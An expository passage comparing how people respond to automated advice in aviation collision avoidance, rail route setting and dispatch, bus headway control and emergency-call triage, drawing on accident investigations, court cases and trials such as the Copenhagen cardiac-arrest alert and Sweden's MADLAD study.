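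Controllers already had a rule against interfering with a TCAS manoeuvre once a pilot had reported it. The controller in Zurich gave both his instructions before the Boeing's crew reported their manoeuvre, and the Tupolev's crew never reported their TCAS order to climb.

Japanese investigators recommended a clear priority for TCAS in July 2002, but the Überlingen collision had already happened. *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* describes how ICAO later changed its flight procedures so that pilots follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, controllers must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

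### Why a fixed rule is better here

Pilots don't have time to apply the override rule to a TCAS order. A crew loses 25 feet of vertical separation for each second it spends discussing the order, so a ten-second debate takes away 250 of the 700 feet the crew was supposed to contribute.

The pilots also don't know what TCAS has told the other crew to do, which is the most important fact, and neither does the controller. Aircraft can now send their TCAS orders to the ground automatically, but the message may still arrive several seconds late, and it doesn't show whether the pilots will obey. A pilot who overrides TCAS to follow a controller's instruction therefore replaces a plan coordinated between the two aircraft with one from somebody who may not know that the first plan exists.

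A rule that pilots always follow the controller would also have prevented the collision at Überlingen, but it would be a worse rule in general. TCAS is a backup that normally gives an order only when the usual separation has broken down or is about to, often because a controller has made a mistake. In Japan, for example, the controller addressed the wrong aircraft. If the controller had priority, pilots would have to ignore TCAS whenever the two conflicted, including in the cases it was built for.

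A harder objection is that following TCAS is safe only if the other crew doesn't move the same way. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS orders and died because the Tupolev's crew disobeyed theirs. But pilots can't tell in advance that the other crew will disobey, and crews rarely move opposite to their orders. In recent European data, they did so after 9 of 270 orders to climb or descend. In the other 261 cases, they moved the right way, though often too slowly, or hardly responded. A crew that obeys its own order will usually still gain separation in such cases.

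The rule has exceptions for dangers that are more immediate than the other aircraft. OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews, gives high ground and a stall as examples. A warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground takes priority over a TCAS order, and TCAS stops giving orders when the aircraft is within about 1,000 feet of the ground.

Pilots should follow TCAS even when they can see the other aircraft. Some manuals in 2002 allowed them to disregard it if they could see a safer course of action. The crews in Japan could see each other, and the Tupolev's crew had seen the Boeing's lights. The BFU concluded that neither crew at Überlingen could judge the other's height or path by eye at night until it was too late.

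The rule works only if the orders are good, and engineers have since improved them. TCAS could already reverse an order in 2002, but it didn't do so at Überlingen. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident, and Eurocontrol's simulation showed that it would have reversed the Boeing's order in time to avoid the collision, provided the crew responded. Version 7.1, which European rules now require, includes better reversal logic.

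ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, chooses its orders differently. Its engineers model how aircraft are likely to move over the next few seconds and define an objective function that assigns penalties to collisions, unnecessary orders and changes of direction. A computer works out in advance which order has the lowest expected penalty in each situation, and the system on board looks up the answer. This method should produce fewer needless alarms. Pilots still receive an order to fly, so they need the same rule as with TCAS.

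### How often pilots comply

Pilots often fail to follow the rule exactly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a Eurocontrol study, analysed 1,176 initial TCAS orders that lasted at least eight seconds. The orders came from a year of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of Europe.

The study measured pilots' compliance in two ways. The strict method counted an order as followed if the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. By that measure, pilots followed 37.9% of orders. The second method allowed five seconds to react and a normal rate of acceleration. By that measure, pilots followed 55% of orders, responded too weakly to 31%, too strongly to 4% and in the wrong direction to 1%, and didn't respond to 9%.

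The strict figures have led to alarming headlines, such as OPSGROUP's report that 34% of aircraft manoeuvred in the wrong direction. But the strict method can count an aircraft as going the wrong way if it was climbing fast when ordered to level off and was still climbing eight seconds later, even if its pilots had started to comply. Michalski and Drozdowski think this method may overstate opposite responses.

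Even the second method seems to underrate the responses of crews who were flying level when the order came. Investigators judged that the Boeing's crew at Überlingen reacted correctly. But eight seconds after the order, the aircraft's recorded rate of descent was only 377 feet per minute, which would count as a weak response under the second method. By 12 seconds it was 1,222 feet per minute, just enough to count as following the order. Many of the crews in the "weak" group may therefore have been obeying, but slowly.

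The results for orders to climb or descend are more worrying, because both accidents involved such orders. By the second method, pilots fully followed only about a third of them and didn't respond to almost a quarter. Of the 38 aircraft flying level when the order came, 24 showed no response after eight seconds. Compliance with orders to level off was higher, at 62% to 69%. TCAS often gives these orders to aircraft climbing or descending quickly towards an altitude a safe 1,000 feet from the other aircraft, where the pilots already planned to level off.

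Radar can't show why pilots didn't comply. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who reported not following 15% of orders. Their most common reason, at 45%, was that they could see the other aircraft. The survey relies on pilots' memory and honesty, so 15% may be too low, but that reason fits what happened in Japan.

In 84% of the encounters in the radar study, only one aircraft received an order. The case for coordination doesn't apply directly to those encounters, and a pilot who can see that the other aircraft is staying level may be right that the order is unnecessary. But the pilot doesn't know whether the other crew has an order too, and a habit of ignoring TCAS when only one crew has an order is likely to carry over to encounters where both do.

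One obvious remedy is for pilots to practise responding to unannounced TCAS orders in simulators, which the Tupolev's crew never had the chance to do. Another is to automate more of the response. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and the flight director, the display that guides a pilot's steering, so that the aircraft can fly the order or show the pilot how to fly it. The case for automation is strong here because the rule already leaves the pilot little to decide.

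Some crews receive no instructions from TCAS. In two weeks of data on 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 1,715 flights on which the system was not operating and 696 on which it could only warn of traffic, often probably because the crew had selected the wrong mode. Another aircraft's TCAS can still react to these flights, but the two aircraft can't coordinate. In *TCAS RA not followed*, a Eurocontrol presentation, Blajev and Drozdowski estimate that TCAS still reduces the risk of mid-air collisions by a factor of about five, and by more if pilots comply better.

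### Japan: two controllers convicted

Japanese prosecutors brought professional negligence charges against the trainee who had mixed up the flights and the controller supervising him. They did not pursue the 747's captain because they lacked evidence.

The Tokyo District Court acquitted both controllers, but the Tokyo High Court convicted them in April 2008. It sentenced the supervisor to 18 months in prison and the trainee to 12, and suspended both sentences for three years. On 26 October 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions by four votes to one. But the majority thought the controllers should not bear sole responsibility, according to The Japan Times' *Making the skies safe for air travel* (2010). Both lost their jobs, because Japanese law required the dismissal of public servants with such sentences. The Japan Times' *Air traffic controllers guilty verdicts final* (2010) reported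 that they were the first air traffic controllers in Japan to be held criminally responsible for a near collision.

The international controllers' federation, IFATCA, condemned the ruling as contrary to just culture. FlightGlobal reported that the federation also objected to the use of accident investigators' material as evidence in a criminal trial, because people may stop talking to investigators if prosecutors can use what they say.

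The objection is persuasive in this case. Saying the wrong flight number is a slip, and the threat of prison does little to prevent slips. Better defences would be a second person who catches the error and a rule telling pilots what to do if nobody does. The supervisor was meant to be that second person, which may explain the longer sentence, but the supervisor could not change the rule.

### Überlingen: managers convicted and Germany held liable

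The Zurich controller never stood trial. A Russian man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him. Swiss prosecutors charged eight other Skyguide employees with negligent homicide, and on 4 September 2007 the district court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four of them.

Three managers received 12-month suspended prison sentences. The fourth person convicted, who was in charge of the maintenance work that night, was fined 13,500 Swiss francs. News reports disagree on that penalty. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) adds 90 days in jail, and The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* gives the fine as 150 francs. The fine was probably 90 daily units of 150 francs, a total of 13,500, which would explain both reports.

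The court found that having two controllers on duty could have prevented the collision, Swissinfo reported. The managers had blamed the controllers' conduct, but the judge rejected the excuse that somebody else might have prevented the disaster. The court acquitted the other four defendants. *Four guilty of manslaughter over air crash* (Paterson, 2007) reports that they included the controller who had been on a break.

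In a separate civil case, Bashkirian Airlines, which had operated the Tupolev, sued Germany for the loss of the aircraft and for protection against claims by third parties such as the victims' families. Germany argued that the Swiss controllers should be liable. DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006) reported that a court in Konstanz ruled against Germany on 27 July 2006. Securing the airspace was a duty of the German state, and the court held that Germany had never validly transferred it to Switzerland. The airline had asked for about €2.6 million, but AviationPros' *Germany to pay damages to Russian airline for 2002 collision* noted that the court left the amount open.

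The ruling meant that compensation for the airline did not have to come from the controller's employer, Skyguide. Germany had let Skyguide run the airspace for years under agreements between the German and Swiss air navigation services, but it could not use those agreements to pass on its liability.

### Causes and punishments

Investigators look for causes, which are not always somebody's fault, and leave questions of liability and guilt to the courts. German law forbids the BFU to assign blame. Comparing the causes the investigators named with what happened to the people involved is still useful. The causes of the Japanese near miss come from *Panel concludes multiple errors caused near-miss of JAL planes*, a news report that a user reposted on the FlyerTalk forum.

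| Event | Cause named by investigators | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Controllers addressed the wrong flight | Both convicted and dismissed |
| Japan | 747's crew followed the controller instead of TCAS | Captain not prosecuted |
| Überlingen | Controller noticed the conflict too late | Killed before any trial |
| Überlingen | Tupolev's crew descended against TCAS | Died in the collision |
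| Überlingen | Contradictory rules on TCAS | No conviction |
| Überlingen | Managers tolerated a single controller at night | Three managers convicted |

Japan punished the two people closest to the mistake, an outcome some researchers would describe as a "moral crumple zone". Switzerland mainly punished people who were not at work that night but had allowed the conditions that made the mistake so dangerous. The Swiss result matches the investigators' findings better, since two of the BFU's three systemic causes concerned Skyguide's management. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

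The Swiss court never had to decide whether the controller who gave the instruction was guilty, because he was dead. Its acquittal of his colleague shows only that taking a customary break was not a crime. The case therefore doesn't show that Swiss courts are more lenient towards controllers.

The contradictory rules contributed to both events, but no court punished anyone for them. It is hard to see whom the courts could have punished, because ICAO, national regulators, the manufacturer and the airlines had each written part of the guidance. Changing the rules did more to help later crews who received conflicting orders than any of the courts' sentences could.

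## Trains, metros and buses: automatic route setting and dispatching advice

In many British control centres, software sets routes for trains all day, and signallers choose when to step in. They have much more freedom than pilots responding to a TCAS order, who have very little to decide.

### Routes set from the timetable

A signaller sets a route by moving the points (the movable rails at a junction) and clearing the signals for a train to pass. As a train approaches, Automatic Route Setting (ARS) looks it up in the timetable and sets the route it needs without waiting for the signaller. If trains are late and two need the same track, a built-in priority rule determines which goes first. As in Germany, the signalling equipment blocks unsafe movements, so a bad choice should cause a delay, not a collision.

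Signallers can switch automatic route setting (ARS) off, inhibit it on one section of track, or set a route themselves before ARS does. They rarely switch it off except in extreme disruption, but they often use the other two methods.

Automatic route setting (ARS) doesn't show which route it will set next. A German dispatcher using ADA-PMB can read a recommendation and reject it, whereas a British signaller has to predict what ARS will do and intervene before it sets the route. If the prediction is wrong, the signaller either does work that ARS would have done or lets the wrong train go first.

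Sometimes the signaller has to act because the software is too slow. Modern Railways' *Informed Sources* gives an example from London, where trains from Elephant & Castle and London Bridge share the tracks through the centre. If a train stands too long at Elephant & Castle, there are only three minutes to decide whether to let the next London Bridge train go first. The planning software can detect the delay, but it works with a five-minute window and can't send a new plan to the route-setting system in time. The signaller has to notice the long stop and change the order by hand.

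Some signallers have turned automatic route setting (ARS) off because they couldn't understand why it chose certain routes or had too little time to correct it, according to Golightly and Dadashi's *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?* This is a serious problem if managers designed the workstation or the timetable assuming ARS would set most routes, because a signaller who turns it off may then have more trains than one person can handle.

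### Ninety minutes beside the signaller

Researchers watched 21 experienced signallers at eight workstations in four British centres. They made 24 observations, each from 4:30 to 6 p.m., and recorded every five seconds what the signaller was doing. Three signallers happened to be on duty for two observations.

| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the screens | 48% | 16% | 73% |
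| Quiet time, such as chatting or making tea | 22% | 4% | 66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4% | 21% |

Signallers spent the remaining time watching level crossings by camera, which only one centre did. Nine per cent of 90 minutes is about eight minutes, and a typical intervention took eight seconds, so the average signaller intervened about 60 times, even though nearly all the observations took place on days with little or no disruption.

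Signallers at the same workstation differed greatly in how much they monitored and intervened, even though they saw almost the same trains at the same time of day. One chose not to use ARS at all. The researchers attributed most of the variation to differences between individual signallers, but habits can't explain all of it. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation, intervened much more on one day than on the other, although both days ran smoothly.

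Signallers didn't stop paying attention for long during quiet periods. None left the workstation for more than three minutes. They sat up and watched closely between interventions, then sat back when they expected little to happen. The operators Bainbridge describes, who watch a display where almost nothing changes, have less reason to stay alert.

The signallers also rated 19 statements about ARS. Their overall trust was neutral. They all agreed that ARS performed well under normal conditions, but many strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption, and most thought it less competent than themselves.

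The researchers compared the eight signallers who intervened least for their workstation with the five who intervened most, to see whether trust was related to behaviour. Those who intervened least were more likely to agree that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions, and they trusted it more overall. The two groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought ARS was, although competence and reliability had been the strongest influences on trust in laboratory experiments.

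The system's competence may still affect trust. These signallers all used much the same system and largely agreed about its strengths and weaknesses, so competence could hardly explain why some trusted it more than others. In a laboratory, researchers can vary competence by making one version of a system worse than another.

The groups were small, and with 19 statements and three activities, about three significant differences would be likely by chance. The researchers found nine, so there is probably a real relationship, but its direction is unclear. Signallers who understand ARS may leave it alone because they can predict what it will do, or those who leave it alone may come to understand it by seeing more of its decisions. The study didn't measure whether interventions reduced delay, so it can't show which signallers relied on ARS too much or too little.

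If understanding matters this much, designers should be careful about how much of the thinking they automate. Charles (2014), in *Using Cognitive Artefacts to Aid Decision-Making in Railway Signalling Operations*, asked people with no signalling experience to move trains to other platforms when a station's plan broke down. Those with an automated electronic tool managed the station more efficiently than those with a list, but those with the list understood the task better. A railway that judged the two tools only by delay would choose the automated one, and its staff might then cope less well if the tool failed.

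### Trust among Chinese subway dispatchers

*Trust in the Automatic Train Supervision System* (2025) reports a larger study, which surveyed 214 experienced subway dispatchers in five Chinese cities about their trust in the automatic system they use to follow and control trains. The researchers kept 160 questionnaires after removing careless or inconsistent ones. They analysed these with structural equation modelling, a statistical method that estimates how attitudes and behaviours are related.

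Dispatchers who found the system's interface clearer trusted it more. Those who said they knew the system well tended to find the interface clearer, but their reported knowledge had no significant direct link to trust. The researchers contrast this with the British finding about understanding.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the two studies used different questions. British signallers rated whether they understood why ARS made its decisions. The Chinese questions on knowledge covered hardware and software, how easily dispatchers could read the state of the line from the interface, and whether the system's wording matched the operating rules, but not why the system made its decisions.

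"Capability redundancy", roughly the system's spare capacity and backups, was also linked to trust. But the researchers dropped the only question about backups because it fitted poorly with the others, leaving one about whether the system had ever had a serious crash and one about whether it detected problems quickly. The result is therefore stronger evidence that dispatchers' trust is linked to reliability than that it is linked to good backups.

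Dispatchers who trusted the system more also relied on it more for routine monitoring, but trust had no significant direct link to how much they relied on it in an emergency. In interviews, dispatchers said they confirm the same information through several channels during emergencies. A metro company therefore can't use a survey of trust to predict how much its staff will rely on the system in an emergency.

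Reliance in routine work predicted reliance in emergencies. That could be good if daily use teaches dispatchers what the system does well, or bad if they carry a habit into conditions where it no longer works. A survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but a simulator exercise with a fault in the system could.

The answers may also be too favourable, because dispatchers filled in the questionnaire under the supervision of their duty managers or more senior staff. The scale counted checking the system against a phone call or message as a sign of low trust, although a dispatcher who checks may trust the system as much as its reliability warrants.

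### Automated trains around Schiphol

Automation on board trains can make more work for the people who direct traffic. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch simulation of trains that accelerate and brake automatically while a driver stays in the cab and remains responsible. The simulation was done for Europe's Rail, a European research programme.

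The simulation covered the line from Hoofddorp to Weesp, which includes Schiphol Airport. Thirteen traffic controllers, six network controllers and seven drivers took part over seven days. Traffic controllers set routes and deal with local delays, while a network controller oversees several traffic controllers' areas and can reschedule or cancel trains. Each team worked first with today's trains and then with automated ones. In one scenario, several trains ran six to ten minutes late. In the other, police held a train at Schiphol and a set of points failed at Diemen Zuid.

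After each run, participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale:

| Scenario | Role | Today's trains | Automated trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays | Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Delays | Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Disruption | Traffic controllers | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Disruption | Network controllers | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The increase was statistically significant for delays but not for disruption. Average trust in automation across all participants fell from 3.5 to 3.2 out of five.

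The extra work came from a mismatch between the trains and the traffic management system. When a Dutch train is late today, the traffic controller changes the time at which its route will be set, but not the planned timetable. Passengers see the original time and the delay. An automated train follows the planned times, so the network controller has to change the plan itself. The simulated system didn't detect conflicts between trains or suggest solutions, so the staff had to do both without help. The trains also ran to the second, while Dutch traffic control plans in minutes.

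Workload rose even though teams always worked with the automated trains second, in scenarios they had already seen, which they said made the work easier. This order makes the result more convincing. But the teams had only brief training with the new functions, and the simulator sometimes broke down. Controllers might find the work easier after a month, especially with software that helped them to replan.

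Traffic and network controllers did not find the system acceptable for real operations in its current form. Dressler and colleagues suggest either adapting the software to Dutch roles, which would require special development for the Netherlands, or changing the roles to suit the European design. Changing the roles would mean retraining staff and moving decisions from people who know a local area to people who oversee several areas.

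Some drivers also wanted the display to show what the automation was about to do, such as when it would brake, because they could be blamed for its errors. A driver who can't tell whether the train is about to brake late must either trust the automation or take over, perhaps too soon. British signallers have the same problem with ARS, but drivers have less time to recover from a wrong guess.

### What a disruption plan has to cover

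After a serious failure, such as a broken overhead line, disruption controllers have to work out which trains can still run, who will drive them and what to tell passengers, as well as deciding which train goes first. Golightly and Dadashi call for software that takes account of these different sides of a disruption and lets staff change its goals as the situation develops.

Suppose that a power failure blocks the line beyond an intermediate station, and software recommends turning a train round there. In this invented case, the plan gives the smallest total delay. The controller still has to check several things that the calculation might omit:

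| Consideration | What could go wrong | How the controller should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Crew hours | The return trip takes the driver over the legal limit | Reject the plan unless a relief driver is available |
| Rolling stock | The train was due to form another service beyond the failure | Find another train or count the cancellation as a cost |
| Crowding | Passengers have to get off onto a platform that is already full | Reject the plan if the platform would become unsafe; otherwise weigh the discomfort |
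| Connections | Passengers miss the last train on a branch line | Weigh the wait, as in the earlier two-train example |
| Promises | The controller has told another company by phone that the train will continue | Weigh the cost of changing the other company's plan |

Promises are the hardest to put into software. Crew rosters and lists of trains already exist as data, but a promise made two minutes ago exists only in two people's memories. Breaking it may do more harm than delaying one train, because the other company may already have sent a bus away or told its passengers to wait.

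Controllers in different companies often agree on plans by phone, and each may hear only part of the plan. They may also have conflicting priorities. Golightly and Dadashi see a major benefit in software that shows everyone the same prediction, even if the plan itself is no better. But it would help only if staff entered their agreements promptly, because a shared screen with missing agreements could make the wrong plan look official.

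Golightly and Dadashi want accountability to stay with the disruption controllers, who should also be able to see the reasoning behind each option. These demands belong together because a controller can't properly explain cancelling a train if the only available reason is that the software ranked the plan first. It would help to know, for example, that the plan saves 400 minutes of delay, needs a spare driver at a named station and doesn't account for connections. The controller could then check the driver and the connections instead of recalculating the delay.

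Controllers also need to be able to change the software's goals. At rush hour it may be best to make a temporary but safe repair and keep some trains running, then finish the work overnight. If engineers discover that the temporary repair won't hold, minimising delay over the next hour becomes the wrong goal. Software still set to minimise short-term delay would keep producing plans that the controller had to reject.

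Finally, Golightly and Dadashi warn that staff may disregard tools they use only in disruptions. People are unlikely to learn an unfamiliar screen while trains are stuck. Controllers would do better to use the same tool on ordinary days, when they can compare its predictions with what happens. Golightly and Dadashi based these recommendations on earlier research into disruptions and automation, and didn't test them on a working tool.

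### Holding buses in Chicago

Bus supervisors in Chicago have tried software that turns some of this informal information into data. *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao, 2025) describes a test of the software, a web app, on two busy routes. Garage clerks used it to record cancelled trips, which they had previously reported by radio or phone. The app then recalculated how long each bus should wait, and a supervisor passed the instruction to the driver.

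The aim was to keep buses evenly spaced. The time between one bus and the next is called the headway. If passengers arrive without checking a timetable, their average wait is

$$\frac{H}{2}\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{H^2}\right)$$

where $H$ is the average headway and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. With a bus exactly every eight minutes, the average wait is four minutes. If the gaps alternate between two and 14 minutes, the same number of buses gives an average wait of 6.25 minutes, because more people arrive during the long gaps.

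A simple remedy is to hold a bus for half the difference between the gap behind it and the gap ahead. If a bus is four minutes behind the one in front and ten minutes ahead of the next, holding it for three minutes makes both gaps seven minutes. The app used this rule as a fallback. Its main advice came from software that learned by trial and error in a simulation of the route, a method called reinforcement learning. The software was trained to reduce the time passengers spent waiting and riding, and its advice had to stay within limits on lateness and holding time.

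| | Route 81, October 2022 | Route 66, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of trial | One week | Two weeks |
| Where drivers received instructions | Terminal | Stops along the route |
| Instructions | 80 | 174 |
| Instructions followed | 28 (35%) | 99 (57%) |
| Change in average wait | −8.7% in the morning, −19.9% in the afternoon | −5.8% |

Rodriguez and colleagues think compliance was higher on Route 66 because a supervisor was at the stop to enforce the instruction. But they also measured compliance differently on the two routes. To count as complying on Route 81, a driver had to leave within 45 seconds of the instructed time. On Route 66, the bus only had to stay at the stop unusually long for the number of people getting on and off. By design, about a tenth of buses with no instruction would have passed that test. The difference between 35% and 57% is therefore weak evidence about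 whether drivers were more willing to cooperate.

Waiting times fell even though drivers missed most of the targets on Route 81. A driver who should leave four minutes early but leaves only two minutes early misses the target but still helps to close the gap. An extra supervisor concentrated on the route, and 6% more buses ran in the afternoon than in the weeks before the trial, and these changes probably helped too. The extra buses alone could account for about six percentage points of the 19.9% fall.

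### Why drivers didn't follow the advice

On Route 81, compliance fell as the instructed departure moved further from the timetable. When drivers were told to leave three to five minutes early and didn't comply, they always left later than instructed, closer to the scheduled time. The Chicago Transit Authority had told drivers that it would not enforce punctuality during the week-long trial, but years of being judged by the timetable may still have influenced them.

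Some drivers also worried that leaving late would cut into their break at the other end of the route. The objective function counted passengers' time but not drivers' rest. Guaranteeing the break would be better than telling drivers to comply, and Rodriguez and colleagues say the software could include the break as a constraint.

On Route 66, some of the holding stops were just before traffic lights. A driver told to wait another 20 seconds might leave while the light is green to avoid waiting through another cycle. If the software doesn't account for the lights, that override may be right. The compliance rates, like the rejections in Frankfurt, therefore don't show how many people made mistakes.

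Drivers who didn't comply were more senior on average. They may have been more confident in their own judgement, or less willing to change their habits. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that junior drivers may get into more situations where they need instructions, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

Supervisors, as well as drivers, sometimes depart from the advice. *Implementing headway-based reliability control on transit routes* (Abkowitz and Lepofsky, 1990) reports that street supervisors in a 1987 Boston trial did not follow the holding instructions consistently, which made the results harder to evaluate. As with SMART, the record should cover everyone who handles the advice. Otherwise, the company may blame a driver for ignoring an instruction the driver never received.

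Mass Transit's *From Research to Practice*, an account of holding trials on three other routes, found that involving dispatchers made drivers more diligent because they knew someone was watching. It also caused confusion, because drivers sometimes had to respond to a collision or roadworks that the dispatcher couldn't see. The article therefore recommends sending instructions directly to drivers and letting them make the final decision.

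Occasional overrides may do little harm. Rodriguez and colleagues cite a 2015 simulation in which holding buses at stops achieved 88% of its maximum benefit even when each bus had only a 50% chance of complying. The benefit dropped substantially when the same buses never complied, because no one corrected the gaps around them. A bus company should therefore worry more about a few drivers who always refuse than about many who sometimes do. It should first ask those drivers why, since a driver who never holds at one stop may be the only person who has noticed that a waiting bus blocks the road there.

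## Emergency dispatch: two randomised trials and a deployment in Seattle

Passengers lose a few minutes when a Chicago bus driver ignores an instruction, but in emergency dispatch a delay that long can be fatal. Call-takers must judge how urgent a call is from what a frightened caller describes. When too few ambulances are free, dispatchers must also choose which patient gets the next one. Software can advise on both decisions, and the EU classes both uses as high-risk. In Copenhagen and Seattle, the call-takers are also dispatchers.

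Two randomised trials, one in Denmark and one in Sweden, tested algorithmic advice on each decision with real patients, so the results don't depend on how people behave in a simulator.

### Copenhagen: an alert for cardiac arrest

When somebody's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it over the phone, send help and talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether a machine-learning model could help. The model analysed calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service and updated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. Once the probability passed a threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert, but if they heeded it, they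 were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor on board immediately.

The trial ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019. The service received 226,130 calls in that time, but the model processed only 169,049 because its servers were too small and sometimes failed. It flagged 5,847 calls, of which 5,242 were eligible for the trial. A random number generator determined whether the dispatcher would see the alert (2,581 calls) or not (2,661 calls). The same dispatchers handled both groups. When no alert appeared, they couldn't tell whether the trial had suppressed one or the model hadn't flagged the call.

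Most of the flagged calls did not involve a cardiac arrest. Blomberg and colleagues excluded those and some others, such as calls where somebody had already started CPR, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 of 318 (93.1%) | 304 of 336 (90.5%) |
| Average time from the model's detection to the dispatcher's recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
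| Calls in which the dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The differences in recognition and CPR instructions were small enough to be due to chance. With samples this size, the observed gain of 2.6 percentage points is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven, so the results don't prove that the alert was useless.

Across all 169,049 calls, which included 1,110 cardiac arrests, the model on its own detected 85.0% of the arrests, and the dispatchers detected 77.5%. But the model also wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other calls, compared with 0.4% for the dispatchers. Because arrests are so rare, more than four in five of the model's alerts were false.

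### Why the better model didn't improve the result

Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all arrests, but 90.5% of the ones the model had flagged, even when they couldn't see the alert. The arrests a model can detect are mostly the ones a dispatcher would recognise anyway, presumably because the caller describes them clearly. An alert can only help with the rest. The gain in overall recognition is

$$s\,(1-r)\,a$$

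where $s$ is the share of arrests the model flags, $r$ is the share of those that dispatchers recognise without help, and $a$ is the share of the remainder that they recognise because of the alert. With $s$ at 0.85 and $r$ at 0.905, the gain can't exceed about eight percentage points even if dispatchers obey every alert. In the trial, the share of flagged arrests that dispatchers missed fell from 9.5% to 6.9%. If that fall was real, $a$ was about 0.27 and the overall gain about two points.

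Blomberg and colleagues sized the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, the gap between the model and the dispatchers in their earlier study. But dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests, so a ten-point gain was impossible. The trial was too small to detect the gain that an alert could realistically produce.

Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers not complying with the alerts, and think in hindsight that they should have given the dispatchers more training. That is probably part of the explanation, but the dispatchers also had reason to doubt the alerts. Across both groups, dispatchers missed 54 arrests that the model had flagged. The model also raised 4,283 false alarms, and in 1,519 of those cases the dispatcher had sent less than the full cardiac-arrest response. So when the model flagged an arrest and the dispatcher didn't suspect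 one, the model was right at most about once in 29 times. A dispatcher who learned from experience to expect such alerts to be wrong would nearly always have been correct.

Obeying the alerts might still be the better policy. It would have meant about 28 extra emergency responses for each extra arrest recognised, and 2.7% more ambulances sent with lights and sirens. That is worthwhile if missing an arrest does more than 28 times as much harm as an unnecessary response. It may well do, since a patient in cardiac arrest has only minutes, though an ambulance on a false alarm isn't available to anyone else. Managers can judge this better than dispatchers, because a dispatcher sees one call at a time and experiences mostly the false alarms.

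The alert also could have saved dispatchers little time, because they recognised arrests about 20 seconds after the model did, whether or not they saw the alert. Those who saw it may have taken it as a reason to continue with the questions they were already asking. The trial may also have understated the benefit, because dispatchers who saw alerts on some calls may have learned from them and done better on calls without alerts.

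### MADLAD: who gets the next ambulance

The Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland have about half a million people and, at peak times, 32 ambulances. Their dispatch centres usually hold an ambulance back for the next life-threatening call, so most of the patients who wait have less urgent problems. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested whether a risk score would help dispatchers choose between these patients. The trial, MADLAD, ran from February 2021 to December 2024, and the second region joined for the last six months.

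The model used 2,367 inputs, mostly the answers to the dispatch nurses' questions and the words in their notes. It estimated the probability of four outcomes and combined them in the proportions

$$4p_1 + 2p_2 + p_3 + p_4$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability that the ambulance crew's first check finds something abnormal, such as poor breathing or reduced consciousness. $p_2$ is the probability that the crew drives to hospital with lights and sirens, and $p_3$ is the probability that it gives treatment such as oxygen or medication. $p_4$ is the probability that the patient enters hospital within 72 hours or dies within 30 days. This last term counts an ordinary hospital admission the same as a death, though few people would consider them equally bad. The researchers chose weights that made the score behave like an established measure of how ill a patient is.

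When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button. In a random half of cases, the software marked the patient with the highest score, using red for high confidence and orange for low. In the other half, it stored the scores without displaying them. Either way, the dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls. According to the trial's registry entry, Uppsala University Hospital's *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low Acuity Patients at Dispatch*, the trial encouraged staff to follow the ranking but didn't require it.

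Dispatchers left out cases in which something outside the score would affect the decision, such as one patient being much closer to the ambulance, lying outdoors in the cold, or already having a nurse beside them. Leaving these cases out made the comparison fairer but also easier for the software. In everyday use, such cases would come up and dispatchers would have to override the ranking.

A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to a patient with the highest or joint-highest National Early Warning Score (NEWS). Hospitals widely use NEWS, which combines vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and temperature. The ambulance crew usually took these readings on arrival, without knowing whether the dispatcher had seen the risk score. The model had not been trained to predict NEWS, so it had no built-in advantage over the dispatchers.

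### Did the score help?

The score probably helped dispatchers slightly. They randomised 1,845 situations, of which 1,245 remained after the researchers removed protocol violations and patients who opted out. By this measure, the ambulance went to the right patient in 68.3% of situations with the score and 62.5% without it, a difference of about one situation in 17. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%, so the score roughly doubled the dispatchers' advantage over chance.

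The evidence for this is fragile. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63, where 1.00 means no effect. Spangler and colleagues estimated some missing vital signs with a method that involves chance, and they report that changing its random seed can change whether the result is significant. They also stopped before the planned 1,500 situations because one of them needed the study for a doctoral thesis.

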